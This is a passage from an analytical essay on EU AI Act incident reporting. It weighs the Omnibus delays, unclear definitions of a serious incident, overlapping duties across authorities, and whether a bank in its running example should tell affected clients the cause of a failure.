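Companies complain most about the cost of the European rules. The EU's legislators partly agreed, writing in the Omnibus that delays in finishing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Without a standard, a provider has to guess what level of accuracy is "appropriate" and may have to redo the work later. That is a strong argument for finishing the standards but a weaker one for postponing incident reports, which describe what happened and do not need an agreed measure of accuracy. The legislators say the changes do not reduce protection. That may be true of the final rules, but people whose benefits or loans depend on a faulty system will wait 16 months longer for them.

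Vague terms add to the burden of reporting. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that much of the definition of a serious incident is undefined or unclear. A provider that doesn't know what "serious harm to property" means may report too little, or report too much as a precaution. The Commission's draft guidance is meant to clarify these terms, which is another reason to finish it.

Overlapping reporting duties are a problem for the bank in the example, which has to describe one failure to two authorities in its first week. It would also have to deal with a third if credit scores were affected. The AI Act already reduces some of the duplication. Article 73 requires the provider of an Annex III system to report only breaches of fundamental rights if another EU law imposes equivalent reporting duties on it. The Omnibus goes further for products by letting the Commission limit some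 of the Act's requirements where product laws offer equivalent protection. It also moves machinery to its own safety law, with matching AI rules due by August 2028. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws. A single entry point is a better remedy than dropping reports, because the authorities need different facts. A data protection authority needs to know whose details reached a stranger, while a financial supervisor needs to know whether other banks use the same supplier.

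Lawmakers have given less attention to the weakness of clients' rights. It makes sense to send reports to authorities first, because a supervisor can compel a company to answer and can compare incidents across firms. But that doesn't justify keeping the cause from clients, since the bank has to write it down for its supervisor by 10 March anyway. Sending the 1,200 affected clients two sentences about the cause would take little effort and would tell them whether to check their other payments to people with similar names.
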